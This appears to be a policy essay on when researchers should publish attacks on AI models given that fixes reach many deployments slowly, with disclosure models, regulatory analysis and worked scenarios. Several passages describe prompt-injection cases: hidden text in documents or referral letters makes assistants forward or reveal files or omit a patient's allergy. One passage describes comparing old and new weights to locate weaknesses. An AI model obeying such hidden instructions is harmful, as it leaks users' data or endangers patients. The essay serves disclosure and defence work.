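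Slow fixes matter more because attackers often keep targeting old weaknesses. In the spring of 2026, attackers tried to exploit a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a tool for testing PHP programs, more than 80,000 times in 30 days, according to Securitricks' *9 Year-Old PHP Vulnerability Keeps Swinging* (2026). Automated scanning takes so little effort that attackers can keep trying even if almost every server has the fix. Counting only one year of exposure for local copies of an AI model may therefore leave out most of it.

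## Does slow fixing count against publishing attacks?

The argument that slow fixing is a reason not to publish an attack on an AI model needs five premises:

1. Publication helps defenders mainly by getting the weakness fixed.
2. Many deployments get the fix late or never.
3. Attackers would not otherwise have the attack.
4. The models that stay unfixed are worth attacking.
5. Withholding the attack costs less than it saves.

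Publishing an attack here means releasing enough detail for a stranger to repeat it. Privately reporting the attack to the developer or publicly stating that a weakness exists carries much less risk.

Each premise can be partly true, so it helps to write the argument as a sum:

net harm of publishing = U × (1 − q) × g − B

U is the total exposure in deployment-days, q is the share of those days on which attackers would have had the attack anyway, and g is the average harm they do on each of the other days. B is what defenders gain from publication that a private report would not have given them.

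Slow fixing directly affects only U. If attackers would have found the attack within a week anyway, or have no use for the models that remain unfixed, publishing it adds little harm even when U is very large.

### Who wants what published

Shevlane and Dafoe come closest to arguing that slow fixing counts against publishing attacks, but they wrote before chatbots were trained to refuse requests, and they worried most about misuse that no software update could stop. Seger and colleagues apply similar reasoning to open weights, and treat the difficulty of getting updates to users as a reason for caution.

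Advocates of AI flaw reporting worry more that too few people hear about a flaw than that too many do. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. Nine of the systems allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations and three accept anonymous reports. Many researchers don't know where to report a flaw, and many jailbreaks end up on social media.

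Longpre and colleagues propose a form that can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The person reporting chooses the recipients. The system keeps no central store of reports, which would attract attackers looking for unpatched flaws. The proposal leaves to future work any flaws that spread through fine-tuning and API connections, so the form doesn't yet cater for people who build on another developer's model, who tend to get fixes last. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a centre that would pass on reports by subject, so that Meta could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3". A company that had fine-tuned Llama 3.3 could presumably subscribe too.

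Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers publish after an embargo, but without the full prompts. Some maintainers of open-source software would stop keeping certain flaws secret at all, because AI tools let anyone find them. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an article proposing that governments, software makers and emergency responders coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. The article counts unsupported old systems among the growing risks.

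### What defenders gain when no fix arrives

Publishing attacks can help people who never receive a fix. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences and found that most fail easily, which a buyer choosing between them could not have learned from the developers' own figures. Publication also lets other researchers compare attacks on several models and look for a common cause, whereas a developer who receives private reports sees mainly the attacks on its own models.

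Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made a version of this argument in 2019. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first criticised OpenAI for holding back GPT-2, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a text generator, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for more openness, since researchers needed the tools to guard against them.

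Small deployers may gain the most from published attacks. If hidden instructions can make an email assistant forward files, the company that runs it can disable outgoing mail within hours of learning about the attack, without waiting for new weights. A large AI developer employs people who might have found the weakness anyway, but a small firm with a fine-tuned model usually doesn't, and organisations that receive private reports don't pass them on by default.

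However, most of these gains don't require the working attack. The buyer needs to know how often the attack succeeds and against which product. The company with the email assistant needs to know that hidden text can trigger forwarding. Deployers checking whether their own filters stop the attack and researchers building new defences do need the prompt, but they can ask for it privately.

The neglected applications that stay unfixed longest benefit least from disclosure, because nobody responsible for them reads security research. Shevlane and Dafoe are also wary of the idea that disclosure lets users decide for themselves, since it may only leave them with a problem that has no good solution. The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about disclosure in general, but it is more plausible for the extra detail that turns a warning into a usable attack.

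### Counting applications or counting people

Studies of late fixing usually count projects or devices, which can exaggerate how many people are at risk. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applications stay on an old model and have 100 users each, while the other 100 follow the newest model and have 50,000 users each. Then 90 per cent of applications lack the fix, but they serve fewer than 2 per cent of users. If most people use AI through a few large services that update promptly, old deployments may put only a small share of users at risk, even if there are many of them.

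The available figures are too mixed to show how far this is true. OpenRouter's customers abandoned Llama within months, but downloads of old Llama models continued in enormous numbers. Kim found that popular GitHub projects replaced retired models as late as obscure ones did, so large applications aren't obviously quicker to switch.

Counting users can also understate the danger. A few outdated systems that protect valuable data, like the firewalls in the PHP2Shell case, can matter more than a million that hold nothing of interest. For a misuse attack, it hardly matters how widely the vulnerable models are used, because the attacker needs only one model that still complies.

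Hosts can put new filters in front of old snapshots, which is a better reason to narrow the second premise. Where they do, slow fixing is mainly a problem for downloaded copies, derivatives, and devices that nobody updates. A researcher with an attack on a hosted model should therefore first ask whether the provider has protected the old snapshots, because if it has, the researcher may not need to wait months for deployers to migrate.

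### Attackers who would have found it anyway

oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) is a mailing-list discussion about what AI tools have done to embargoes in open-source software. Jacob Bachmeyer argued there that anyone who asks a language model a similar question will get a similar answer, so "LLM-discovered vulnerabilities should be considered already publicly known". Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, supported this with a report that several independent groups using AI had found the same flaws during embargoes. A participant from the Linux kernel project reported duplicates too, in the oss-sec archive of the discussion. If the second finder is honest, the maintainers get a duplicate report. If not, an attacker exploits the flaw while they are carefully keeping it secret.

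ROI AI (2026), which had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, said nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. But Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project had received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs.

That estimate gives a rough idea of attackers' chances of finding a flaw on their own. Suppose honest finders discover each flaw independently and at random, with an average of λ finders per flaw. Among flaws that somebody reports, the share with only one report is λ / (e^λ − 1). If that share is two thirds, λ is about 0.76. Attackers who search just as hard with the same tools would then find a given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−0.76), or about 53 per cent. With a quarter of the effort, the probability would be 17 per cent. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so the true chance for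 a flaw that somebody has already reported is probably higher, but a third of bugs having duplicate reports doesn't mean that attackers know every flaw.

These figures are for bugs in public source code, which many people can search with the same AI tools. Attacks on AI models vary more in how hard they are to find. Anyone might find by chance a simple rewording that gets past a filter, but testers needed well over a thousand hours to find one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. Few scammers would make that effort, so publishing such an attack would give it to many people who could not have found it.

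A fix can itself reveal the weakness. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes how Hyunwoo Kim noticed that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. Kim followed the usual practice of sharing a further patch publicly but explaining its security importance only to a closed list of engineers. Somebody else saw the patch, worked out why it mattered and said so publicly, which ended the embargo. Even a rough idea of the flaw may be enough to find an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who had only that when their AI agents found one, before the public patch existed.

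An attacker could learn from a fix to an AI model in a similar way. An attacker who has both the old and the new weights could use a program to send the same thousand harmful requests to each version and pick out those that only the new one refuses. This would show where the old model was weak, though not necessarily how to exploit it. Someone who can only query a hosted model learns less from a new filter, because they can no longer query the old version for comparison.

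If the fix reveals the attack, a researcher's silence protects unfixed deployments less than it seems. But people with old copies are then in danger as soon as the developer releases the fix. Bagnall concludes that AI makes it more important for everyone to patch at the same time, at least against opportunists with little skill. He adds that much may depend on how software is deployed. Some engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning upgrades to its cloud software, while small programs on their own computers update without help.

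*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents an economic model in which a software maker discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and each user decides whether the protection is worth the trouble of installing it. In the model, disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can easily find unknown flaws themselves. Otherwise the update shows them a flaw they would have struggled to find, and leaves users who don't install it worse off.

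By this reasoning, AI strengthens the case for disclosure wherever it makes attacks easier to find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports a measurable change in the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Faster discovery makes attackers more likely to find an attack even if no one publishes it, but faster exploitation increases the damage to anyone who updates late.

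Independent discovery also has to be likely among the attackers who matter. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service may already have a jailbreak that thousands of less skilled people may not. Two students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Their success proved that people with their training could do it, but it is little evidence that people without that training could.

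### Whether an unfixed model is worth attacking

People who want to misuse AI often have other models to choose from. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes an attack that began on 31 August, when a single operator directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote exploits for two bugs disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first real victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, and an operator who has such a model has little need to jailbreak an old version of a hosted model.

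The harm from misuse when a jailbreak is published depends on how much more the unfixed model can do than the best model that needs no jailbreak. People can fine-tune an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses, and share the result. Suppose a hosted model appears in January and one of these modified models matches it in September. A jailbreak published in July gives misusers about two months of help they couldn't otherwise have had. The old snapshot may stay unfixed for years after September, but the published jailbreak then adds almost nothing to what misusers can already do.

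The same reasoning applies even more strongly to jailbreaks of open-weight models. Anyone who can train away a model's refusals gains nothing from a prompt that gets around them. The prompt mostly helps people who can run the model but don't know that a modified version exists. So a new jailbreak often matters least for the unfixed copies that contribute most to exposure.

In attacks on users, the attacker is after the target model's access, so the quality of the attacker's own model makes no difference. Even the best model won't let a fraudster read a company's mail, but hijacking the company's email assistant might. An old model with access to a mailbox and a payment system is therefore worth attacking even if nobody would choose it for anything else, and its weakness may make it easier to fool.

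A model's value as a target depends on its permissions. An assistant that can approve refunds gives an attacker a way to steal, while one that only summarises public news offers little. Researchers usually can't see what every downstream deployer has connected to a model, so when an attack works through documents or messages, it is safer to assume that some deployments that get the fix late have something worth stealing.

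### Whether publicity speeds up fixes

Withholding an attack may remove the developer's reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long a body acting in the public interest should keep a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a patch. It concludes that vendors typically release patches later than would be best for society, because users bear much of the harm from delay, and that the public body should therefore shorten the period of secrecy. Giving the vendor more time also doesn't always produce a better patch.

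A simplified version of such a model shows the mechanism. Suppose a vendor spends c/τ to release a patch after τ days, so faster patches cost more. Until the patch is released, users lose l a day while the flaw is secret and L a day once it is public. The vendor loses only a fraction λ of what users lose, for example through lost sales. Let c = 1,600 l, L = 16 l and λ = 1/4.

| | Formula | Best time to release the patch |
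|---|---|---|
| For the vendor, if the flaw stays secret | √(c / λl) | 80 days |
| For society, if the flaw stays secret | √(c / l) | 40 days |
| For the vendor, if the flaw is public from the start | √(c / λL) | 20 days |

If the public body announces that it will publish on a given day between day 20 and day 80, the vendor's best choice is to release the patch on that day. The body should choose day 40.

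This works well if everyone installs the patch at once, but slow fixing can make publication do more harm than good. Suppose 30 per cent of users never install the patch. Publication on day 40 raises their losses from l to 16 l a day for the remaining 325 days of the year, which adds 0.3 × 15 × 325 = 1,462.5 l. The faster patch saves at most 20 l. On these invented figures, publication reduces total losses only if fewer than about 0.4 per cent of users never install the patch. A smaller rise in attacks after publication would raise that threshold. But users without the patch would still face extra losses every day, while hurrying the vendor brings only a one-off gain.

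The vendor in this example responds to the deadline, so once it has released the patch on day 40, publishing the attack puts no further pressure on it. A researcher could therefore warn the developer that they will publish the attack if the fix is late, and keep the details private if it is on time.

Arora and colleagues also consider users who can protect themselves without a patch, as an AI deployer can by adding a filter. Disclosing sooner lets these users act sooner, but it hurts those who can't protect themselves, so overall losses can sometimes rise. AI users differ in the same way, since a bank can write a filter overnight and the owner of an AI toy can't.

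The best-known evidence that publicity makes vendors patch faster comes from a later study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed data from the group covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests that people tended to report the most severe flaws privately, and that vendors fixed those first. It concludes that, after adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, patches took 35 per cent longer when the report was private. The difference was about 90 per cent for minor flaws and 13 per cent for severe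 ones. An improved version put the average difference at 63 per cent.

The statistical output in the post seems to show the opposite, however. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that the event, here a patch, comes sooner, and the average effect of private reporting is positive. So vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner, unless the labels for private and public reports in the data are the reverse of what the post describes. The first version also fitted the data poorly, by the post's own account, so Shape of Code is weak evidence for either side.

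Some AI companies would probably benefit from the pressure of publication. The maker of Grok had known about one attack for about two months, and it still worked when it became public. Maintainers also have to work to keep a flaw secret, as a participant in the oss-security discussion points out, and that work is wasted if somebody else finds the flaw with the same tool.

But publicity puts pressure mainly on the developer of the original model, and much of the delay comes later. Most deployers in Kim's study let even a shutdown date pass, and news of a jailbreak is unlikely to move deployers like these. It might move a company with a famous product, or one whose customers could sue. A researcher can hurry a developer by setting a deadline, but has no similar way to pressure a thousand unknown deployers.

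### A fix that reaches 99 per cent in a day

Suppose 100,000 companies run an email assistant that obeys hidden instructions. The developer releases a fix, which 99 per cent of the companies get after one day and the other 1 per cent never get. If the researcher publishes at once, the companies that get the fix are exposed for a combined 99,000 days in the first year, and the 1,000 that don't are exposed for a combined 365,000.

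Waiting one day avoids the 99,000 days and has almost no downside. Waiting a month achieves nothing more, because the remaining 1,000 companies will be just as vulnerable then. To protect them, the researcher would have to keep the attack secret for as long as those companies use the assistant.

The case for secrecy then depends on whether attackers would find the attack anyway and whether those 1,000 companies are worth attacking. If attackers have a 30 per cent chance of finding it each year, the chance that they still haven't found it after five years is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. Permanent secrecy therefore protects the companies less each year, while researchers still lack the details. If most of the 1,000 are abandoned test projects, the researcher should publish after a day. If some of them handle payments, it would be better to warn them first, and to keep the working prompt private if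 they can't be reached.

For a misuse attack, the 99 per cent matters much less, because a misuser needs only one unfixed copy that strangers can use. The decision to publish then depends on whether that copy offers anything the misuser couldn't get from a freely available model.

### One hospital with a very capable model

Suppose a provider has retired a highly capable snapshot for everyone except one hospital, which needs time to test a replacement. Only one deployment lacks the fix, so exposure can't exceed 365 deployment-days a year. But an attacker might hide instructions in a referral letter that make the model leave a patient's allergy out of a summary. The argument for withholding the attack depends almost entirely on how much harm it could do at the hospital.

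It is also an easy case to resolve. The hospital is the only customer, so the provider can call it directly, and it can also put a filter in front of the snapshot. Withholding the attack for a few weeks does little harm to other defenders, and after that there are no unknown users left to protect. If the hospital refused to move for years and the filter didn't work, there would be a stronger case for continued secrecy, but also for the provider switching the model off.

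An outsider who wants help with a weapon can't use the snapshot without getting into the hospital's account. The answer would be different if the provider still sold the same snapshot to the public, because a published jailbreak could then help anyone who wanted to misuse it and had no equally capable model. The provider's decision to keep selling would then matter much more than the hospital's delay.

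### A million toys with a weak model

Now suppose a million talking toys contain a small model that nobody can update, and a known phrase makes them discuss subjects unsuitable for children. Exposure is 365 million toy-days a year, far more than in the other two cases, and it continues until families throw the toys away.

Yet the argument for secrecy is weakest for toys. Someone who wants a model's help to do harm has no reason to ask a toy. A stranger who wants to upset a child has to get the toy to hear the phrase, perhaps through a video, and gains nothing by it. Children may also set off the behaviour by accident, as testers of the talking bear Kumma did in ordinary conversation.

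Publicity is also the only realistic defence, because no fix is coming. Parents have to switch the toys off or the maker has to recall them, and neither will happen if nobody knows about the problem. The exact phrase would add little to a public warning, but publishing it would probably do little harm.

That would change if the toys were connected to the internet and the phrase made them record a child and send the recording to anyone who asked. Each toy would then be worth attacking, and no fix would make the phrase safe to publish while families still had the toys.

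## Disclosure and update practices that allow for slow fixes

A researcher who finds an attack can choose when to publish it and in how much detail. Providers can change how updates reach their customers, and the law can require manufacturers to keep supplying updates. Each of these measures helps somewhat when fixes are slow, but most work badly for copies that stay unfixed for years.

### Waiting for users as well as the developer

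Google's Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it (Google Project Zero, 2019). If they don't, it publishes on day 90. A maker that commits to releasing a fix within the next 14 days can have that extra time, but the team still publishes the details by day 120.

For over a decade before this "90+30" policy and its predecessors, the team's researchers let makers choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Since February 2015, makers have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the 14 extra days. The deadline very probably helped, although there is no comparison group and other improvements in the industry may explain part of the change.

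These figures measure when makers release a fix, whereas the 30 days are a guess at how long users need to install it. Thirty days is much too short for derivatives of AI models. In the earlier example of one fixed parent and five makers, the developer published corrected weights on 1 July, so the details would have come out on 31 July, but the quickest of the five makers wasn't ready until 15 August.

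A researcher could instead wait until a chosen share of deployments has the fix. In the earlier formula, f is the share that never gets it and h is the half-life of fixing. The wait until only a share x remains unfixed is

t = h × log₂((1 − f) / (x − f))

If nine in ten deployments must be fixed, x is 0.1. A service-side fix with a half-life of one day reaches that level in 3.3 days. A fix for local copies with a half-life of 180 days takes 765 days if 5 per cent of copies never get it. If 30 per cent never get it, the formula has no solution and the researcher would never publish. The rule therefore needs a latest publication date, and people with unfixed copies lose their protection on that date.

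Somebody also has to count how many deployments have been fixed. A host can count requests to each snapshot, and Apple or Google can count updated devices, but nobody can count downloaded copies. The companies with the best figures may prefer to keep the attack secret, so a researcher would need a way to check those figures.

Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help. Its reports typically cover one part of an attack, turning that part into a reliable attack takes a lot more work, and a patch usually follows soon after a vendor misses the deadline. This reasoning doesn't apply to a jailbreak that works on an abandoned derivative, because the prompt is already a complete attack and no patch is coming. Project Zero also observes that attackers who wait for published flaws prefer those that need little further development.

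### Announcing that a flaw exists

Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected companies before publication because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Downstream companies may therefore learn of a flaw only when the details become public.

In July 2025 the team began a trial called Reporting Transparency to alert downstream companies earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the affected product, the organisation that received the report, the date of the report and the 90-day deadline, but no technical details. Willis hopes this will lead suppliers and the companies that depend on them to communicate better about security, and so shorten the upstream patch gap. Suppliers with no downstream companies get only unwelcome attention, but they receive a minority of the team's reports.

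The trial has not yet produced good evidence about that gap. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public tracker for the year, listed 57 closed reports. For 46 of them, the date when the first known user device was protected was "Unknown", which may mean only that nobody checked a device. For the other 11, it was the same as the date of the fix, mostly because the maker delivers updates straight to users, as Microsoft does for Windows.

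Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* and its 2026 tracker contain only one case with different dates for the fix and for the first phone known to have it. Samsung fixed a flaw in its image software on 7 October 2025, and the first phone known to have the fix was a Galaxy S24 Ultra on 28 October, 21 days later. By November, six of the flaws reported in 2026 had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

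Attackers would learn little from an early announcement, since they already assume that every AI model has a jailbreak. The medical company in the earlier example needed 45 days to fine-tune and test its model again. If it had heard in early June that a fix was coming, it could have prepared its training data and tests before 1 July. But a maker that doesn't follow security news would miss both the announcement and the fix.

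### Describing the weakness and offering a test

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose describing a jailbreak in general terms and keeping the full prompts confidential, which is a form of partial publication. A useful description would state which models are affected, what kind of weakness is involved, how often the attack succeeds and what a deployer can do without new weights. Deployers also need a way to find out whether their own application is affected.

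A test for hidden instructions can be a harmless version of the attack. A researcher might publish a document with hidden text that tells an assistant to end its summary with a nonsense word. If the word appears, the assistant follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads. But an attacker can replace the harmless instruction with one to forward the file, so this kind of test is safe to publish only if the technique is already well known.

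For a new technique, the researcher could run the test privately. The deployer would give the researcher temporary access to its application and get back a success rate. But whoever runs the application can record the prompts, so an attacker could pose as a deployer to collect them. The researcher would have to check who is asking, and somebody would have to pay for the service for as long as the vulnerable derivatives stay in use.

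Project Zero publishes technical details, and often code that demonstrates the flaw, because defenders use them to check that a fix is correct and to choose temporary protections. Attackers who study the patch can usually work out the flaw anyway. When only some details are public, fewer people check the fix, and an incomplete one may go unnoticed for longer.

A description of a flaw also becomes more useful to attackers over time. AI agents have already found an exploit from little more than a rough idea of the flaw, and later agents will presumably need less. Withholding the attack prompt may protect a hosted model for the few weeks it takes to fix, but it is much less likely to protect a copy that somebody is still running in five years.

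### Whether jailbreaks get public identifiers

Companies use the public numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list to identify what to patch. Scanning tools can compare the list with the software a company has installed, but jailbreaks usually don't get a number.

OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour or content from its CVE policy, and asks people to report them through other channels. It assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install.

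NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this division. It argues that a CVE should describe a specific, fixable weakness, whereas all models are open to certain kinds of attack. NVIDIA compares a model to a database that runs whatever commands it receives. If an application passes a stranger's commands to the database, the flaw is in the application. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned during training, because the harmful behaviour is in a particular file.

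*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) notes that a problem with a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. One bad answer may be due to chance, while a software flaw can usually be reproduced on demand.

NVIDIA is right that a number meaning "this model can be jailbroken" would be uninformative. Its argument is weaker when a developer has released corrected weights for a particular attack, because a number could then link the affected file to the fixed one. Such a number would meet NVIDIA's own test, since it would help users such as the five makers in the example identify and correct the problem.

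An identifier helps only people who know what they are running. Many derivatives don't record which version of the parent they came from, so a scanner would have nothing to match. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues for a standard severity scale so that organisations can decide which jailbreaks to deal with first. A scale would help a bank with a security team, but not a volunteer who has stopped maintaining a model.

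### Updates that arrive by default

Kim's study suggests that most late migrations come from neglect, so it matters what happens when a programmer does nothing. Providers could offer an alias that moves to a corrected version of the same model but never to a new generation. A deployer would choose it once and then get safety fixes without editing any code. The provider would have to pay for corrected versions of older models, and even these could break some applications.

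A provider can also put a warning in every answer from an old model, where software can read it but users don't see it. The warning reaches the application even if the employee who was the email contact has left. But a program that ignores error messages will ignore warnings too. The dog-breed app that returned "Golden Retriever" after its model had shut down would have kept working normally while the warnings arrived. A provider could draw more attention by switching the old model off for an hour, well before the final shutdown. Customers would complain about the outage, but they would also discover which of their products depend on the model.

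Models on people's own devices need an update channel. The maker signs each new model file digitally, and the device installs only files with a valid signature. This stops a stranger from replacing the model, as they can on an open Ollama server. The device should also refuse a signed file older than the one it has, or an attacker could restore the vulnerable version. The maker could arrange for another organisation to take over the signing key if it closes, so that fixes can continue.

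### Retiring weak models sooner

Retiring a hosted model ends attacks on it but breaks every application that hasn't switched to another model. A longer notice period means fewer broken applications but keeps the vulnerable model in service longer.

Suppose 1,000 applications use a snapshot and 80 per cent of them would migrate late with 60 days' notice. Kim's estimate of the effect of notice implies that about 47 per cent would migrate late with 180 days' notice, so the longer notice would keep about 330 applications from breaking. If all 1,000 keep the old model until it shuts down, the longer notice would also add 120,000 deployment-days of exposure, or about a year for each application saved. Kim's estimate probably exaggerates the benefit of notice, so the added exposure per application saved may be higher. It would be lower if many applications moved early.

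Providers can avoid much of this conflict by setting the retirement date when they launch a model, as Microsoft does. Customers then have 18 months' notice, and the model doesn't stay in service longer than planned. The conflict returns only if somebody finds a serious attack and the provider wants to retire the model early.

In that case the provider can first withdraw the model from the people most likely to misuse it. It could refuse new customers at once, keep serving existing customers whose identity it has checked, and stop the model from sending messages or making payments. A good filter around the old snapshot would make early retirement less urgent, so the provider could give the usual notice. If the filter fails and the model can help with serious crimes, retiring it early would do less harm than keeping it available, even if some applications break.

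### Objections to forced upgrades

Deployers can object to a forced upgrade for the same reasons they pin a version. Some ChatGPT users objected when they lost GPT-4o. *AI in every product*, an article from the law firm CMS, adds that a provider's update can change a product's security assumptions overnight.

These objections are strongest when the person who refuses the update is also the one at risk. Someone who runs an old model on a laptop without an internet connection endangers hardly anyone. A company whose old assistant reads its customers' documents is risking other people's information, so its preference for the old model should count for less. In a misuse attack, where the user talks the model into helping with something harmful, a right to keep the old version on a provider's servers would also let attackers keep using the vulnerable model.

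Providers could let deployers postpone an update long enough to test it, perhaps 30 days, with a temporary filter in the meantime. They could also offer researchers old snapshots in a restricted service without tools or private data. Neither arrangement would satisfy people who want permanent access to their old chatbot.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to tell buyers when support for a product ends. They will also have to deal with its vulnerabilities for a minimum of five years, or for its expected lifetime if that is shorter. Security updates will have to install automatically where that suits the product, unless the user opts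 out.

Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that they cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more information within 72 hours and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. CMS puts the maximum penalty for breaking the Act at 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, but doesn't say which breaches would attract it.

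The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) lets the manufacturer give the details only to those users if wider publication could help attackers. On this reading, European law already accepts a form of partial publication. The Commission approved the final guidance in July 2026, but it isn't binding.

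### Whether the Act covers models

The Act doesn't clearly cover a file of weights on its own. It defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", which the draft guidance explains as machine code or source code. Weights are numbers that such code reads. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission may address the overlap with the EU's AI Act in later guidance.

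The position is clearer when a company builds a model into a product and sells it. CMS considers that company the manufacturer, whether the model is open-weight or comes through an API. The company must therefore assess the model's risks as it would those of any other component. The Act would cover a talking toy with a model in its memory if the toy connects to a phone or the internet. Cars and medical devices are exempt because they have their own rules.

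Most hosted models fall outside the Act. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that a standalone cloud service isn't a product. A remote service counts as part of a product only if the product needs it and the manufacturer designed it or had it built to order. OpenAI's model therefore doesn't become part of a toy that uses its standard API, but the toy maker still has duties for the toy, including for the risks the API brings. The draft guidance encourages manufacturers to have such providers tell them about changes, but it doesn't oblige the providers to do so.

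Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a product takes on the manufacturer's duties, and this may include developers who create derivatives by fine-tuning a model. CMS calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of such a modification. Under the draft guidance, a change is substantial if it alters the product's purpose or adds risks that the original assessment didn't cover, however small the change is. Teaching a model the vocabulary of medical records might not meet that test, but teaching it to recommend treatments probably would.

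Under the same test, a security update usually isn't a substantial modification, so a manufacturer can release it without reassessing the product. New weights that resist an attack but also add abilities may be a substantial modification. This gives manufacturers in Europe a reason to release safety fixes separately from new abilities, which is hard when one set of weights determines all of a model's behavior.

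The Act's duties mostly don't apply to free downloads. Orrick explains that free and open-source software isn't considered to be on the market under the Act if its maker charges nothing for it and doesn't use it to make money in other ways. The volunteer who compressed the medical model would therefore have no duties. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services might have some, if weights count as software.

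The maker of a derivative mostly needs warnings from the developer of the parent model, but the Act also mainly requires reports in the other direction. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component has to report it to whoever maintains the component, and share any fix it has written. According to the draft guidance, this duty doesn't apply to a manufacturer that has made its own independent copy of open-source software and no longer relies on the original for fixes.

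The Act can cover a flaw that has no CVE number. From December 2027, manufacturers may not put a product on the market with a known exploitable vulnerability. Under the draft guidance, a flaw counts as known if it is in the CVE list, if a researcher has reported it privately, or if the press has covered it prominently. A flaw that lets a hidden instruction make an assistant leak files fits the idea of a vulnerability well. A jailbreak that gets a user help with a crime but leaves the product's own security intact fits less clearly.

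### British rules and the EU AI Act

Britain's rules for consumer products that connect to the internet or a network, in force since April 2024, require much less. Manufacturers may not use the kind of universal default password that Mirai exploited. They must publish a contact for people who find flaws and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, but the law doesn't say how long that period must be. The rules cover a model built into a smart speaker as part of the speaker's software, but not weights downloaded to a laptop, because the weights are not a connected product.

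The EU's AI Act applies to models themselves, and the European Commission lists its rules for general-purpose AI models among those already in force. Providers of these models must give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of the models' abilities and limits. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 also agree to answer these companies' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. A developer could use these channels to warn its customers about an attack, but neither the Act nor the code requires a warning for each new jailbreak or a corrected version of every old model.

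Models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few derivatives come near that threshold, so most of their makers have no duties as model providers.

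### One attack on three deployments

Suppose that on 1 June 2028 a researcher reports the attack from the earlier example, in which hidden text in a document makes a model reveal other documents it is reading. The developer offers the model as a hosted service and publishes its weights. By 8 June the researcher has announced, without giving details, that a report exists. The developer releases corrected weights on 1 July.

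An accounting firm uses a pinned snapshot of the hosted version. On 10 June the host puts a filter in front of every snapshot, and the researcher repeats the attack many times on the old ones, including through resellers. If the attack almost always fails, the researcher can publish the details on 10 July, even though the firm hasn't changed its model, and the host can retire the snapshot on the planned date. If the filter works badly, the host should stop the old snapshot from reading several clients' documents at once and retire it earlier, and the researcher would do better to wait until then to publish.

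Full publication on 31 July, 30 days after the fix, would come before any of the five makers of derivatives, including the medical company, was ready. The researcher can publish a description that day and advise giving any model only one patient's documents at a time, so that it has no other patient's documents to reveal. This requires a change to the application's code, not new weights. The researcher can offer private tests to makers who prove who they are, and withhold the hidden text until at least 10 October, when the slowest of the five is ready. There may be other makers nobody knows about, but a longer wait would help them only if they eventually learned of the problem.

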